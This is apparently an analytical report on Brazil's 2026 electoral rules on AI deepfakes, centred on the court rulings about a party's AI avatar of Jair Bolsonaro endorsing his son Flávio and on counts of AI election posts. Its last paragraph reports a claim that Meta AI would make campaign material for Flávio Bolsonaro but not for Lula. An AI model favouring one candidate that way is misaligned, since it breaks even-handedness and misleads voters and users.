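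The rest of the speech was in the first person. The avatar complained of being "imprisoned and silenced" by an unjust decision, and said that no prison would silence the millions who believed in Brazil. It asked the audience to welcome with open arms "the person I chose to replace me", his son Flávio. The speech did not use the words "vote for", but it ended with the slogan that the future was "Flávio Bolsonaro President".

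The party and the candidate livestreamed the convention on their YouTube channels and left the recordings online. The campaign had considered the legal risks, and its lawyers concluded that the video complied with the TSE's rules and the terms of Jair Bolsonaro's detention, according to aRede's *Campanha de Flávio descarta punição por IA de Bolsonaro em convenção* (2026). The Workers' Party disputed both conclusions.

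### Prison or house arrest?

In July, Jair Bolsonaro was under house arrest, serving a prison sentence at home. *Electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes him as imprisoned, while *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes him as under house arrest.

The Supreme Court had convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup. Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who supervises the sentence, recorded it in *Execução Penal 169* (2026) as 27 years and three months, to begin in a closed prison. The court later let Bolsonaro serve it at home on humanitarian grounds. His first 90 days at home had ended by the end of June, according to InfoMoney's *Moraes recebe defesa de Bolsonaro antes de decidir sobre manutenção da domiciliar* (2026). On 1 July the prosecutor-general, Paulo Gonet, recommended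 keeping him at home for health reasons, Macia (2026) reported in *PGR defende que Bolsonaro siga em prisão domiciliar*.

The terms of Jair Bolsonaro's house arrest barred him from using social media, even through other people, and from letting them post videos or photos of him. In July, his son Flávio read out a letter from him on social media. The prosecutor-general's office concluded that the letter broke the terms because it was meant to reach a wide public and influence the election, but the office still supported house arrest, according to Jornal de Brasília's *PGR defende manutenção da prisão domiciliar de Bolsonaro* (2026).

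On 17 July, Moraes agreed that the letter was a breach and tightened the terms. He banned visits with a political purpose until the end of the elections, and banned the circulation of political or electoral manifestos by any means, "including by third parties". His reason was that Bolsonaro's conviction had suspended his political rights. Mac Cord (2026) reported in *Ex-presidente não autorizou vídeo, diz defesa* that Bolsonaro's visits stopped that day and that Flávio could not see him for 90 days.

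On 24 July, Kusumoto (2026) reported in *O argumento de Bolsonaro em recurso contra decisão de Alexandre de Moraes* that Bolsonaro's lawyers had appealed against the new restrictions. The party showed the avatar the next day.

### Two courts, two questions

The TSE had to decide whether Flávio Bolsonaro and his party had broken electoral law with the video, and the Supreme Court had to decide separately whether the video violated the detention terms.

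| | Electoral law | Detention terms |
|---|---|---|
| Court | TSE | Supreme Court |
| Judge in charge | Nunes Marques | Moraes |
| Who complained | Federation of PT, PCdoB and PV | PT alone |
| Main target | Flávio Bolsonaro and the Liberal Party | Jair Bolsonaro |
| Did Jair Bolsonaro's consent matter? | Not to the deepfake ban, which applies "even with authorization" | Yes, it could send him back to prison |

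The answers could differ. A video made without AI, such as a message filmed in Bolsonaro's living room, could have broken his detention terms without being a deepfake. The avatar might still have been a forbidden deepfake even if Bolsonaro had been free.

### The case against the video, and the defence

The Brasil da Esperança federation, which consists of the Workers' Party (PT), the Communist Party of Brazil (PCdoB) and the Green Party (PV), filed the complaint with the TSE. It alleged that the video was early campaigning, because the party showed it three weeks before the official campaign began, and that it was a banned deepfake.

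The law on early campaigning lets politicians praise a future candidate before 16 August as long as they do not explicitly ask for votes. Under Resolution 23.610, a request can count as explicit without the words "vote for" if other words carry the same meaning. In its filing to the Supreme Court, PT argued that the speech was an explicit endorsement that transferred Bolsonaro's political capital to his son, and that its last line was a campaign slogan with the candidate's name and the office he wanted.

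The party's lawyers answered at the TSE on 28 July. They called the avatar a "technological puppet", a modern version of the cardboard figures, masks and T-shirts that parties have always used (Mac Cord and Souza, 2026, *Vídeo de IA: Moraes quer explicação*). They said that the presenters had told the delegates it was AI, that the watermark confirmed this, and that asking delegates to welcome someone fell far short of an explicit request for votes. They also saw nothing unlawful in a political leader endorsing an ally. They recalled that in 2018, when Lula was in prison, the Workers' Party candidate Fernando Haddad had worn a Lula mask and used the slogan "Haddad is Lula".

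The Haddad comparison is a strong reply to the complaint about political capital, since the Workers' Party had itself openly relied on a jailed leader's popularity. It is a weaker reply to the deepfake charge, because the avatar delivered new sentences in Bolsonaro's voice, which a mask can't do. Paragraph 1 of Article 9-C specifically covers creating a person's image or voice to favour a candidacy.

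The disclaimer did not clearly help the party. It answered any charge of deception, but the TSE had held in the May 2026 celebrity case that a complainant need not prove that a fake could mislead anyone. The party therefore needed the court to depart from that ruling or to find that the ban did not cover the event.

In *Moraes ameaça candidatura de Flávio com casos discrepantes* (Rechmann and Ramalho, 2026), Alexandre Rollo, who teaches electoral law, argued that a deepfake has to be fake. Jair Bolsonaro really did support his son, and had said so in letters that Flávio published in December and July. The constitutional lawyer Vera Chemin, also interviewed for the article, stressed that the party had shown the video at its own convention, where the law allows propaganda aimed at party members.

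Rollo's argument would be stronger if the avatar had only reported the endorsement. Bolsonaro's support was real, but he never gave this speech, and his lawyers said he had not approved it. Judge Azevedo Marques made a similar point about the football video in August.

Chemin's argument seems stronger because it could defeat both accusations. If the video was internal party material, it was not early campaigning, nor was it subject to the deepfake ban, which applies only to electoral propaganda. The live stream is a serious problem for this argument, because a party that wants to address only its delegates doesn't need to broadcast to the whole country on YouTube. But parties routinely let the public watch their conventions, and treating every streamed speech as a public advertisement would make the exception for internal events almost useless.

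José Jance Marques, a lawyer who researches AI at the University of Brasília, gave another reading of the rules. He told Souza (2026), in *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE*, that nothing forbids people to make avatars of themselves. This seems to conflict with the words "even with authorization" in paragraph 1, but it shows that there was still little agreement about the ban two and a half years after the court wrote it.

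### Moraes asks who gave permission

At the Supreme Court, PT argued that the video did the same thing as the letter but was more serious, because it came less than ten days after the order and reached a mass audience. The party also argued that the ban mentioned third parties to stop others from spreading Bolsonaro's messages for him, and that "by any means" had to include AI.

Moraes gave Bolsonaro's lawyers 48 hours to say whether he had authorised the use of his image and voice. Moraes wrote that if Bolsonaro had agreed, it would be a serious new breach that could send him back to a closed prison. If he had not, Flávio Bolsonaro and the party would have disregarded the order themselves, and the video could be a deepfake under electoral law.

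The second half of this reasoning does not fit the TSE's rule very well. Moraes described a deepfake as synthetic content that links someone to a candidate or cause without that person's express authorisation, but authorisation makes no difference under Article 9-C. Bolsonaro's son could not have used his father's consent as a defence at the TSE, and the lack of consent did not by itself prove that the video was a deepfake.

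The lawyers answered that Bolsonaro had not authorised the avatar, and could not have, because he was cut off from contact. They added that his sons had used his public image in politics ever since his presidency and that he had never objected. They attributed this to the natural trust between a father and his children. Their answer protected Bolsonaro from the charge of breaking his own terms, but also suggested that his sons did not need his permission.

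Marques doubted that anyone could have made the avatar without Bolsonaro's participation. He told Souza that the main commercial cloning services require the person to read out phrases and codes in a live check, and that they keep records they could share with the TSE. Those records could help an investigator, but the services' rules don't prove that Bolsonaro took part. Taylor Swift and Barack Obama presumably did no live check for the AI versions of them that the candidate in Fortaleza used, and there are hours of recordings of Bolsonaro that someone could use with software that doesn't require one.

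Moraes also wrote that the video might amount to misuse of the media and abuse of political and economic power, for which a candidate can lose the right to run. He cited the TSE's 2026 rule on synthetic content and two precedents, the Fortaleza case and one from Angra dos Reis, in Rio de Janeiro state. In the Angra dos Reis case, a candidate handed out about 80,000 leaflets implying that Jair Bolsonaro supported him, when Bolsonaro was backing his opponent.

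Rechmann and Ramalho point out that both cases ended in fines and involved endorsements that did not exist. The cases are therefore weak support for removing a presidential candidate over an endorsement that everybody knew about. The lawyers Rechmann and Ramalho interviewed thought Moraes had prejudged an electoral matter in a case about carrying out a criminal sentence.

Three of the TSE's own judges were also unhappy because they regarded the subject as part of the October contest and therefore a matter for the electoral court, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Ministros do TSE veem interferência de Moraes em cobrança sobre IA* (2026). Nunes Marques, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court, had meanwhile told the press that AI was part of everyday life and that using it should not be treated as a crime. He was in charge of the federation's complaint, so each side could point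 to a judge who seemed to have made up his mind early.

The detention question was then left without a clear answer. In August, Gonet opposed Bolsonaro's appeals and recommended keeping him without visitors, according to *PGR é contra recursos e recomenda manter Bolsonaro sem visitas* (Freitas and Abrão, 2026). Moraes did not carry out the threat to return Bolsonaro to prison in the weeks after the convention, and Bolsonaro was still under house arrest on 1 September. *PGR defende volta de visitas de Flávio a Bolsonaro* (Girotto, 2026) reported that on 6 October Gonet said he saw no reason to maintain the ban on Flávio's visits, which was due to end a week later. There is no sign that the Supreme Court had ruled on the video itself by then.

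### The August sessions

The TSE's full court can decide a complaint within a week, but this one took about five weeks. Nunes Marques first called the judges together on 13 August to see whether they could agree on an approach before judging the case, Correio Braziliense reported. They were due to discuss the limits of AI again on 18 August, focusing on the convention video, according to Brasil de Fato's *TSE discute limites para uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições* (2026).

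The official campaign began between those two dates, so campaigns had to decide whether to use avatars and cloned voices while the court was still debating what the ban meant. The May ruling suggested that they should not, but the judges were seeking a common position, a strong sign that the ruling might not last.

On Tuesday 25 August, André Mendonça, the court's vice-president, proposed a legal test based on whether the result is lifelike enough to pass for an authentic record, whatever tool produced it (Ribeiro, 2026, *Brazil's electoral court is still arguing over what a deepfake actually is*).

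This was a considerable change from May, when Mendonça had joined a unanimous ruling that treated the quality of the editing as irrelevant. It would allow obvious cartoons, and probably São Paulo's Ken video. It also fits his reasoning in the football case eleven days earlier. But judges would again have to decide how realistic content must be to be prohibited, a question that had divided the regional courts in 2024.

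The test's result for the avatar could depend on how much of the video the judges considered. The video could easily pass for a genuine recording if they considered only the face and voice, which the Workers' Party called identical to Bolsonaro's, but not if they considered the whole clip, which began by announcing that it was a simulation. Judging the whole clip is more lenient toward honest campaigns, but anyone can trim the opening seconds before sharing the video, leaving only the watermark. A week later the court adopted a definition based on realism, and Abrão (2026) reported in *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* that a majority had declined to punish the candidate.

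## What did the court decide on 1 September 2026?

Several of the court's AI rules were in place before its session on Tuesday 1 September. The blackout dated from March, and The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps* had listed the labels, the deepfake ban and the ban on chatbot recommendations as existing rules. On the morning of the session, Imirante's *TSE avalia novas regras para IA nas eleições de 2026* (2026) presented it as one about new rules, and said the judges would probably keep their ban on deepfakes and on avatars that deceive voters.

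The March deadline had long passed, so the TSE could only interpret its existing rules, to which it added a definition of "deepfake". According to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026), the decision could affect more than 50 other cases, including some about faked endorsements and invented opinion polls.

### The definition

Under the thesis that the court adopted, AI content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to simulate a real recording, according to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026). Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026) divides the definition into three requirements, all of which the content must meet:

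- it is synthetic, meaning that someone produced or manipulated it with AI or equivalent technology;
- it has enough realism;
- it creates or alters the image or voice of a person, who may be living, dead or fictitious.

The thesis also mentions a person's *manifestação*, which *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (AP, 2026) translates as "speech". A deepfake is unlawful only if it is also electoral propaganda. The court did not change the text of Article 9-C, so the content must still aim to help or harm a candidacy, and consent is still no defence.

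Most of this repeats paragraph 1 of the article, and the important addition is realism. Nunes Marques, who wrote the leading vote, gave two groups of examples that he would not count as deepfakes. The first is stylised avatars, drawings and caricatures that do not look real. The second is adjustments to picture or sound quality, logos, idents and other graphics. He seems to have taken the second group from the exemptions to the labelling duty in Article 9-B. The first group is new, and it protects much of the political humour that the May ruling had put at risk.

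AI content can be unlawful even if it isn't highly realistic, contrary to the headline in Meio News. An AI cartoon without a label still breaks Article 9-B. The opening sentence of Article 9-C still bars campaigns from using any fabricated content, however crude, to spread damaging falsehoods. An invented poll would normally fall under that sentence, since a chart of fake percentages doesn't need to show anyone's face.

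### Who voted for what

The court split three times:

| Question | Result | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the convention video break the rules? | No, 4–3 | Nunes Marques, Mendonça, Toffoli, Ferreira | Villas Bôas Cueva, Azevedo Marques, Aranha |
| Does streaming a convention automatically turn an endorsement into early campaigning? | No, 4–3 | Apparently the same four | Apparently the same three |
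| Does the deepfake ban apply only to electoral propaganda? | Yes, 5–2 | The same four and Aranha | Villas Bôas Cueva, Azevedo Marques |

All three Supreme Court justices on the bench voted with the majority on every question. The two practising lawyers, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha, thought the video was unlawful. The two judges from the Superior Court of Justice, Antonio Carlos Ferreira and Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, disagreed with each other.

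News reports differ on what the 5–2 vote decided. AP says that it approved the definition. Meio News and TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) say that it limited the ban to electoral propaganda. The Brazilian account is probably more accurate, because Meio News treats each vote separately and names the two dissenting judges. But the reports may describe a single vote on a text that contained both points, since Terra reports that the same two judges also objected to the definition.

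If the five judges approved the whole text, Aranha accepted the realism requirement. If they voted only on propaganda, the requirement may have had just four votes, and replacing one judge could reverse it on a court whose membership changes often.

Reports also differ on what the court refused to do about the video. TVT News says it rejected a fine, which would suggest a final decision. Meio News says it rejected an urgent request from the Workers' Party's federation, which could leave the rest of the case open. Either way, Flávio Bolsonaro and his party left the session without a penalty.

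### Why the majority cleared the video

Nunes Marques reasoned that the avatar's speech was not early campaigning, because the Liberal Party had addressed it to its own members and it did not explicitly ask for votes. The deepfake ban covers only electoral propaganda, so it did not apply.

He did not think the live stream changed this. Under the thesis, a judge must consider an endorsement's content, language and context, and the people it addresses. The word "automatically" means that the court did not declare every streamed convention lawful. A candidate who turned to the camera and asked viewers at home to vote for her could still be campaigning early.

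Nunes Marques also said he could not infer an intention to get round electoral law from the use of AI at the convention. He stressed that the court was only now defining the limits of its rule, as new forms of communication appeared. This reasoning has some appeal because the party had taken legal advice, but it fits badly with the May judgment, which he had joined. That judgment described the deepfake ban as objective, so good intentions should not have helped the party.

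Some accounts of the decision emphasize the date more. AP describes the convention as a private event before the official announcement of the candidacy, and Terra notes that it took place before the formal campaign. The date alone can't explain the result, because early campaigning is unlawful, so the majority also needed the argument about audience and content.

The realism requirement made no difference to the result. A convention speech that is not propaganda falls outside the ban, whether or not the avatar looks like Jair Bolsonaro. The judges therefore announced a test of realism without having to apply it, and lower courts got no example of how realistic a video must be to meet it.

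### The three dissents

Villas Bôas Cueva defended the position he had written for the court in May, that synthetic content made to help or harm a candidacy is a deepfake, however unrealistic it looks. Azevedo Marques also thought that the resolution already banned deepfakes broadly. In August, he had argued that attributing invented words to someone is itself a falsehood, and a realism test does not address that concern, since an unrealistic video can also contain invented words.

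The text of paragraph 1 supports them, at least on this point, because it contains no reference to realism. The majority can respond by citing the usual meaning of the word "deepfake" and the overlap with Article 9-B.

Aranha agreed with the majority that the ban applies only to propaganda, but disagreed about this video. She, Villas Bôas Cueva and Azevedo Marques argued that even if the avatar was lawful inside the convention, it became unlawful when the party showed it live on social media. According to TVT News, the dissenters also thought the AI manipulation should count whether or not the speech explicitly asked for votes.

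Article 3-A of the campaign rules gives that last argument some support. It treats a message before 16 August as early campaigning if it asks for votes or if it carries electoral content by a means forbidden during the campaign. A paid billboard, for example, can be unlawful early campaigning even without the words "vote for", because billboards are forbidden during the campaign. A realistic clone of a politician seems to be another forbidden means.

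The majority's thesis makes it hard to argue that a deepfake turns a message into propaganda. If deepfakes are forbidden only in propaganda, a party can reply that its message must already be propaganda before the ban applies. This reasoning is rather circular, but so is the dissenters', which assumes that the ban applies in order to show that it does. The rules didn't clearly settle whether to decide first if the message is propaganda or if the ban applies.

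Limiting the ban to propaganda is still easier to defend than adding a realism test. Paragraph 1 doesn't mention propaganda, but the opening sentence of Article 9-C does, and the purpose of the whole resolution is to regulate it. Deciding what counts as propaganda is difficult when a party speaks to its members in front of a national audience.

### What happened to the May ruling?

All three dissenters had joined the unanimous May ruling, but so had three of the four judges in the majority (Nunes Marques, Mendonça and Ferreira). The fourth, Toffoli, did not take part in the May ruling, according to the panel list in the TSE judgment. Cármen Lúcia was still president at the time.

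Toffoli's arrival may therefore have decided the result, although nobody can know how Cármen Lúcia would have voted on the avatar. He was not an obvious opponent of strict rules. At a regional seminar in the Dominican Republic, he had stressed the rigour of Brazil's rules on AI in campaigns, according to TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026).

The two decisions are partly compatible. In May, the court held that a complainant need not prove that a fake could mislead voters. In September, it required the fake to resemble a real recording. A judge can assess that resemblance by watching the fake, without evidence of how the audience reacted, so the test could still be "objective" in that sense.

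But the May judgment also held that falsifying content for electoral purposes is sufficient for a violation, and in September the court no longer treated it as sufficient. Evandro Leitão, the candidate who lost the May case, had argued that the ban doesn't cover crude and obvious fakes. Less than four months later, the court adopted most of that argument.

Part of the explanation may be that the May appeal was minor, over a fine from a past election. The September case involved a presidential candidate and dozens of pending lawsuits, and the judges had spent several sessions on it. It would have been better for the majority to explain openly why it no longer accepted the earlier reading.

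### Does realism mean the ability to deceive?

A test based on appearance would depend on whether the video looks and sounds like a genuine recording, while a test based on deception would depend on whether a voter would believe that the event shown had happened. The two tests usually give the same result. An exception would be a photorealistic video of Lula walking on the moon, which looks like a real recording but which hardly any voter would believe.

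The reported thesis refers to simulating a real recording, which favours a test of appearance over one of plausibility. *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição* (Coura, 2026), a report for the legal news site JOTA, describes the requirement as "realism and verisimilitude". That wording allows for both tests, since a moon walk can look realistic without being plausible. Terra explains realism as the capacity to confuse voters.

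Mendonça's proposal of 25 August is the best evidence for the deception test. Agência Brasil's *Mendonça propõe tese para julgamento sobre deep fake no TSE* (2026) reproduces the text, which requires realism "objectively apt" to make people wrongly think that the statement, behaviour, fact or circumstance shown is authentic. He proposed it while ordering the removal of a video of Flávio Bolsonaro, whose campaign said the scenes were fake. Under that wording, the moon video would be lawful with a label, because nobody would think the moon walk was real.

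The version the court adopted seems to leave out Mendonça's phrase about a false perception. The majority may have preferred the simpler test of appearance, or may only have wanted a shorter sentence. In most cases, a judge will probably ask whether an ordinary voter could mistake the clip for a real recording. São Paulo's court asked a similar question about the *Barbie* video in 2024, and the risk is again that judges in different places will imagine different voters.

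### Can a label save a realistic deepfake?

The majority decided the case on propaganda, so it did not need to rule on whether the convention video's spoken notice and watermark mattered. They probably did not, but the court passed up a good opportunity to say so.

A label is irrelevant if the test is appearance, because the cloned face and voice are equally lifelike with or without it. If the test is deception, a campaign can argue that a clear notice stops voters from thinking the recording is real. The August decision on the football video gives this argument some support. In that case, the TSE treated realistic AI images of politicians as a failure of transparency and let the author repost them with a label.

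There are two good reasons to reject it. Article 9-B already requires labels on AI content, so if a label also made a deepfake lawful, the ban would add little except heavier penalties for leaving the label off. Also, as with the convention video, anyone can trim off a spoken notice before sharing the clip.

A careful campaign should therefore treat realistic clones as forbidden, even with a label. This applies to the narrator's voice in the earlier hospital video, which a campaign cloned with her permission. The September ruling does not help her much, since a good clone sounds exactly like a real recording of her. A photorealistic AI nurse who praises a candidate also meets all three requirements, because the definition still includes fictitious people.

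### Five cases under both readings

The table assumes that each video is meant to help a candidate.

| Case | May reading | September test |
|---|---|---|
| The Bolsonaro avatar at the convention | A deepfake, though the May case was not about a convention | No breach, because it was not propaganda |
| The same clip in a television advert | Forbidden | Almost certainly forbidden |
| A labelled cartoon avatar of Bolsonaro | Probably forbidden | Allowed, unless the voice is a realistic clone |
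| Leitão's celebrity video | Forbidden | Probably not a deepfake, but needs a label |
| A real speech with the wind noise removed | Probably allowed | Allowed without a label |

The convention ruling would give little protection to a television advert with the same face, voice and notice, because the advert would be aimed at voters during the official campaign. The notice would be the party's only serious defence, and relying on it would be a large risk. AP reports that broadcasters had to carry 14 minutes a day of short campaign adverts, as well as 12½-minute blocks for the presidential candidates, so campaigns had many opportunities to air such an advert.

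The ruling makes the clearest difference for the cartoon. Under the May reading, even a drawn Bolsonaro with an AI voice could have been a deepfake. But under the resolution, audio alone can be a deepfake, and the September ruling did not change that. If the cartoon speaks in a perfect copy of Bolsonaro's voice, a listener who isn't looking at the screen hears what seems to be Bolsonaro. A campaign would be safer with an impressionist or an obviously artificial voice.

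Leitão described his video as clearly humorous and crudely edited. If that is right, it does not simulate a real recording. But the regional court cancelled the fine because it doubted the video's effect on the race, not because it found that the video looked fake. A judge would have to watch the video again to decide that question. The original complaint also objected that the video did not disclose the use of AI, and that objection would apply whether or not the video looked real.

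Removing wind noise does not create or replace anything a person said. Read very literally, paragraph 1 forbids altering a voice, but there is little sign that judges applied it to ordinary sound repair. After September, a campaign can cite Nunes Marques's list. The exemption does not cover repairs that change the content. Training slides from TRE-MT, the regional court of Mato Grosso, list replacing sound components and placing narration over background audio among the AI uses that campaigns may make but must disclose. If software wrongly guesses a word that the wind had drowned out, the campaign has added a word the speaker never said, in the speaker's own voice. That could be a deepfake even though the rest of the speech is real.

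### Is the narrower ban an improvement?

The dissenters' objection about conventions is serious. A party can now invite its members to a hall, show them a lifelike clone of its most popular politician and stream the event to millions of people. It has a good defence as long as the clone does not ask for votes. The same reasoning could apply beyond conventions. If the praise that the law allows before 16 August is not propaganda, the deepfake ban might not apply to a party that posts a realistic clone of a governor praising its candidate in June.

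In 2026 this gap did little further damage, because the conventions had ended on 5 August and the official campaign had begun before the court ruled. Once the campaign began, nearly everything a candidate published to win votes counted as propaganda. The gap will matter more before the 2028 municipal elections. The TSE has until March of that year to close it. It could apply the deepfake ban to anything a party streams to the general public, while leaving parties free to show what they like to people attending in person.

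The vague threshold is a bigger problem for the campaign itself. In reports of the thesis, the threshold is variously "a degree of realism", "sufficient" realism and a "high" degree of realism, which are different standards. A campaign that makes a semi-realistic avatar, like a character in a video game, can't easily tell whether it meets the threshold. Platforms have the same problem on a much larger scale. As AI tools improve, campaigns will find it easy to make convincing fakes and may have to work harder to make a video look artificial.

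Vagueness is a drawback, but the May reading was clear largely because it banned so much. It would have stopped a candidate from publishing a labelled cartoon of a rival that no one could mistake for news. A politician can also lose the candidacy or the seat for using a deepfake, which is a good reason to limit the ban to material that could plausibly pass as real.

The definition also removes part of the inconsistency that Coura and colleagues criticized in February. It covers content that AI has "produced or manipulated", so it does not depend on whether someone started from old footage of Bolsonaro or typed a prompt, as their draft did.

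Changing the rule during the campaign is harder to justify. The court announced its definition 16 days after official campaigning began. A candidate who followed the May ruling would have avoided cartoons and parodies for the first two weeks, while a rival who risked using them would have benefited from the change.

In 2012, the Supreme Court held that a change in the TSE's case law during an election should apply only from the next election, to protect people who had relied on the old interpretation. The case, Extraordinary Appeal 637.485, concerned a mayor who had moved to another city to run again. A broad reading of that precedent would have kept the May interpretation in force until after October. A challenge would have gone to the Supreme Court, where three of the four judges in the September majority also sit.

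The majority's answer is reasonable because the law was not really settled before September. Regional courts had disagreed since 2024, and the TSE's own judges had treated the celebrity video and the football video differently within about three months. The new definition of a deepfake was also more lenient, so it did not penalize conduct that the May ruling had allowed. Without a decision, each judge handling the more than 50 pending cases would have had to choose between two readings of the law until the election.

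The realism requirement seems better than a ban on every imitation of a human being, and announcing it in September was probably better than waiting until after the election. A sentence on whether a label matters and an example of a video realistic enough to prohibit would have helped campaigns more than the court's general formula.

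## What happened between the ruling and the runoff?

Three weeks after clearing the convention avatar, the TSE ordered Flávio Bolsonaro to take down a video that linked Lula's son, known as Lulinha, to the diversion of money from the INSS, Brazil's social security agency. The court threatened to fine him if he left the video up. Tarde's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026), published on 22 September, reports the order and describes the video as a deepfake.

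The September definition can easily cover a video like this, provided it looked real. Article 9-C does not require the person shown to be a candidate, as long as the fake helps or harms somebody's candidacy. But the order gives lower courts little guidance on how realistic a fake has to be. If the video's factual accusation was clearly false, a judge could also have banned it as a fabricated falsehood, regardless of how realistic it looked.

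A Tarde tagged the story as early campaigning, so the video may date from before 16 August. If so, the court presumably saw the video as propaganda, unlike the avatar's speech.

### October's disputes about context

Several of the TSE's October removal orders in the presidential race concerned the misleading presentation of events, a problem much older than AI. The court ordered Flávio Bolsonaro to delete a video about cocaine use at a pro-Lula demonstration, according to Bahia Notícias' *TSE manda Flávio Bolsonaro remover vídeo falso sobre uso de cocaína*. The images were older than the demonstration, and the judge thought that viewers could take them for scenes from the event because the post did not give their source. Article 9-C also covers facts taken out of context, so a judge can rule on such a video without defining "deepfake".

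The court also gave Flávio Bolsonaro and Nikolas Ferreira, a federal deputy, 24 hours to remove a video that used children to criticise Lula (Macia, 2026, *TSE manda Nikolas e Flávio excluírem vídeo que usa crianças*, 14 October). The judge called the video "second-generation disinformation", a phrase Brazilian electoral judges have used since 2022 for true facts combined to support a false conclusion.

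Two days before the runoff, Justice Marco Bellizze granted a request from Lula's campaign and ordered the removal of a post from a channel called *Tropa do Flávio* ("Flávio's Troop"). His reason was that the post spread facts out of context, according to *Ministro do TSE manda remover publicação em canal 'Tropa do Flávio'* (Gullino, 2026). The article's tags suggest it was a WhatsApp channel. If so, the exemption for private messages would not have protected the post.

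Lula's side also lost cases. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE manda retirar do ar publicações de Lula, Janja e deputados* (2026) reported on 9 October that the president, his wife Janja and several deputies had to take down posts criticising Flávio Bolsonaro. The orders took effect immediately, although the full court still had to review them.

Brazil had a similar experience in 2024, when forecasts of mass deepfakes did not come true, according to ITS Rio's guide for journalists on AI and elections. Most of the disinformation was traditional, such as selectively cut videos and lies about the voting process, and officials and fact-checkers could still verify the deepfakes that did circulate.

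Still, these few orders are a weak basis for judging the whole campaign. They all concern the presidential race, while the regional courts handled disputes about governors and legislators. News outlets also tend to report removals more than refusals, so these cases cannot show how often judges rejected complaints.

News reports gave several versions of the new rule. On 18 September, Yuge described the ban on deepfakes that help or harm a candidacy as absolute, without mentioning realism. *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (Bezerra, 2026), published on 2 October, limited the ban to content that could deceive voters. Agência Brasil's *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório* (Balduino, 2026) came closest to the court's thesis. Depending on which article it read, a campaign could have thought a photorealistic but absurd video was lawful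 or unlawful.

### How Lupa counted AI posts

The fact-checking agency Lupa ran VigIA, the best-known tracker of AI content. The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026) reported on 24 October that the tracker had found 1,423 AI-made election posts since 16 August, 54% of them unlabeled.

By 28 September, according to Bezerra, researchers had recorded 1,941 political posts that looked suspicious. They had examined 972 of these with Recod.ai, an AI laboratory at the University of Campinas, and confirmed the use of AI in 920. They checked the posts with three detection tools and assessed the tools' results themselves.

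Crítica's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026), a report on the tracker's first 11 days, lists 282 cases from social networks and messaging apps. Of these, 202 were on Facebook and 62 on Instagram, so few can have come from other services. The counts may reflect where the researchers could look more than where Brazilians came across AI content, since outsiders cannot search private WhatsApp groups.

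The tracker confirmed AI in 95% of the posts it examined, which suggests that its researchers mostly collected posts that already looked artificial. A fake good enough to raise no suspicion would not have been counted, even though the September ruling was mainly aimed at such fakes. Detection tools can also miss fakes. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026), they often did in an earlier study by Lupa and FAAP, a university in São Paulo, that covered at least 40 viral AI videos and images from February to June.

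The true number of AI posts was therefore higher than 1,423, probably much higher, because nearly 1,000 of the suspicious posts were still unchecked at the end of September. The researchers did not draw a random sample, so nobody can use their figures to estimate a national total.

### Who labelled, and who did not

By 28 September, 371 of the 920 confirmed posts carried an AI label and 549 (60%) did not. The unlabelled share was 54% in late October.

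Both figures cover the whole campaign to date, so this fall understates the change among newly added posts. At 54%, about 768 of the 1,423 posts had no label, roughly 219 more than in September. That means about 44% of the 503 posts added to the tracker since then lacked a label. Campaigns and platforms may have become more careful. But some of the added posts probably came from the September backlog, so the 44% does not describe October alone.

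Candidates and parties seem to have labelled their AI posts far more often than others did. Official campaign accounts published 24.5% of the 920 posts, or about 225, and candidates or parties were responsible for 75 of the unlabelled ones. If "official campaign accounts" and "candidates or parties" cover the same group, about a third of the campaigns' AI posts had no label, compared with about two thirds of everyone else's.

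A third is still a poor result for the people the labelling duty mainly applies to. In September, when the tracker had found 37 unlabelled AI posts on official accounts, Lupa's founder, Cristina Tardáguila, stressed that they did not come from anonymous users. Those posts appeared in the first 11 days of the campaign, and the next 33 days added only 38 more. The campaigns may have improved after a bad start, though the backlog makes this uncertain too.

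The difference between campaigns and other users was even wider for deepfakes. Lupa classified 554 of the 920 posts as deepfakes. Candidates or parties published 29 of them, and ordinary users, including anonymous accounts, published the other 525. Beatriz Farrugia, who was responsible for the study, said this made enforcement harder because it is difficult to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. The heaviest penalty in the rules, losing a candidacy, also can't deter users who aren't running for office.

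### What the posts were for, and whom they showed

The most common purpose was to promote a candidate, which 414 of the 920 posts (45%) did. About a quarter attacked a candidate or someone else, and a similar share was humour or satire.

Lula appeared about twice as often as Flávio Bolsonaro in the tracker, and also in a separate count by two research groups, Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab, which covered the months before the official campaign:

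| Count | Period | AI posts | Lula | Flávio Bolsonaro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab | 1 January to 16 August | 413 | 112 (27%) | 57 (14%) |
| Lupa, first results | 16 to 26 August | 282 | 115 (41%) | 56 (20%) |
| Lupa, later results | 16 August to 28 September | 920 | 379 (41%) | 190 (21%) |

Lupa's count includes favourable and humorous posts as well as attacks. Of the posts that showed Lula, 39% were humorous or satirical and 34%, or about 129 posts, attacked his candidacy. Of those that showed Flávio Bolsonaro, 40% were favourable and 28% humorous. If these categories do not overlap, at most about 60 posts attacked him, so Lula was attacked at least twice as often in this collection. A sitting president would probably attract more attacks in any case.

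AI tools may also have treated the two sides differently. On 14 October, *MetaAI diferencia candidatos nas eleições brasileiras* (Pacheco, 2026) summarised a Folha de S.Paulo report that Meta AI would create campaign material for Flávio Bolsonaro but not for Lula. Such a difference would be hard to reconcile with the court's ban on chatbots that favour a candidate.

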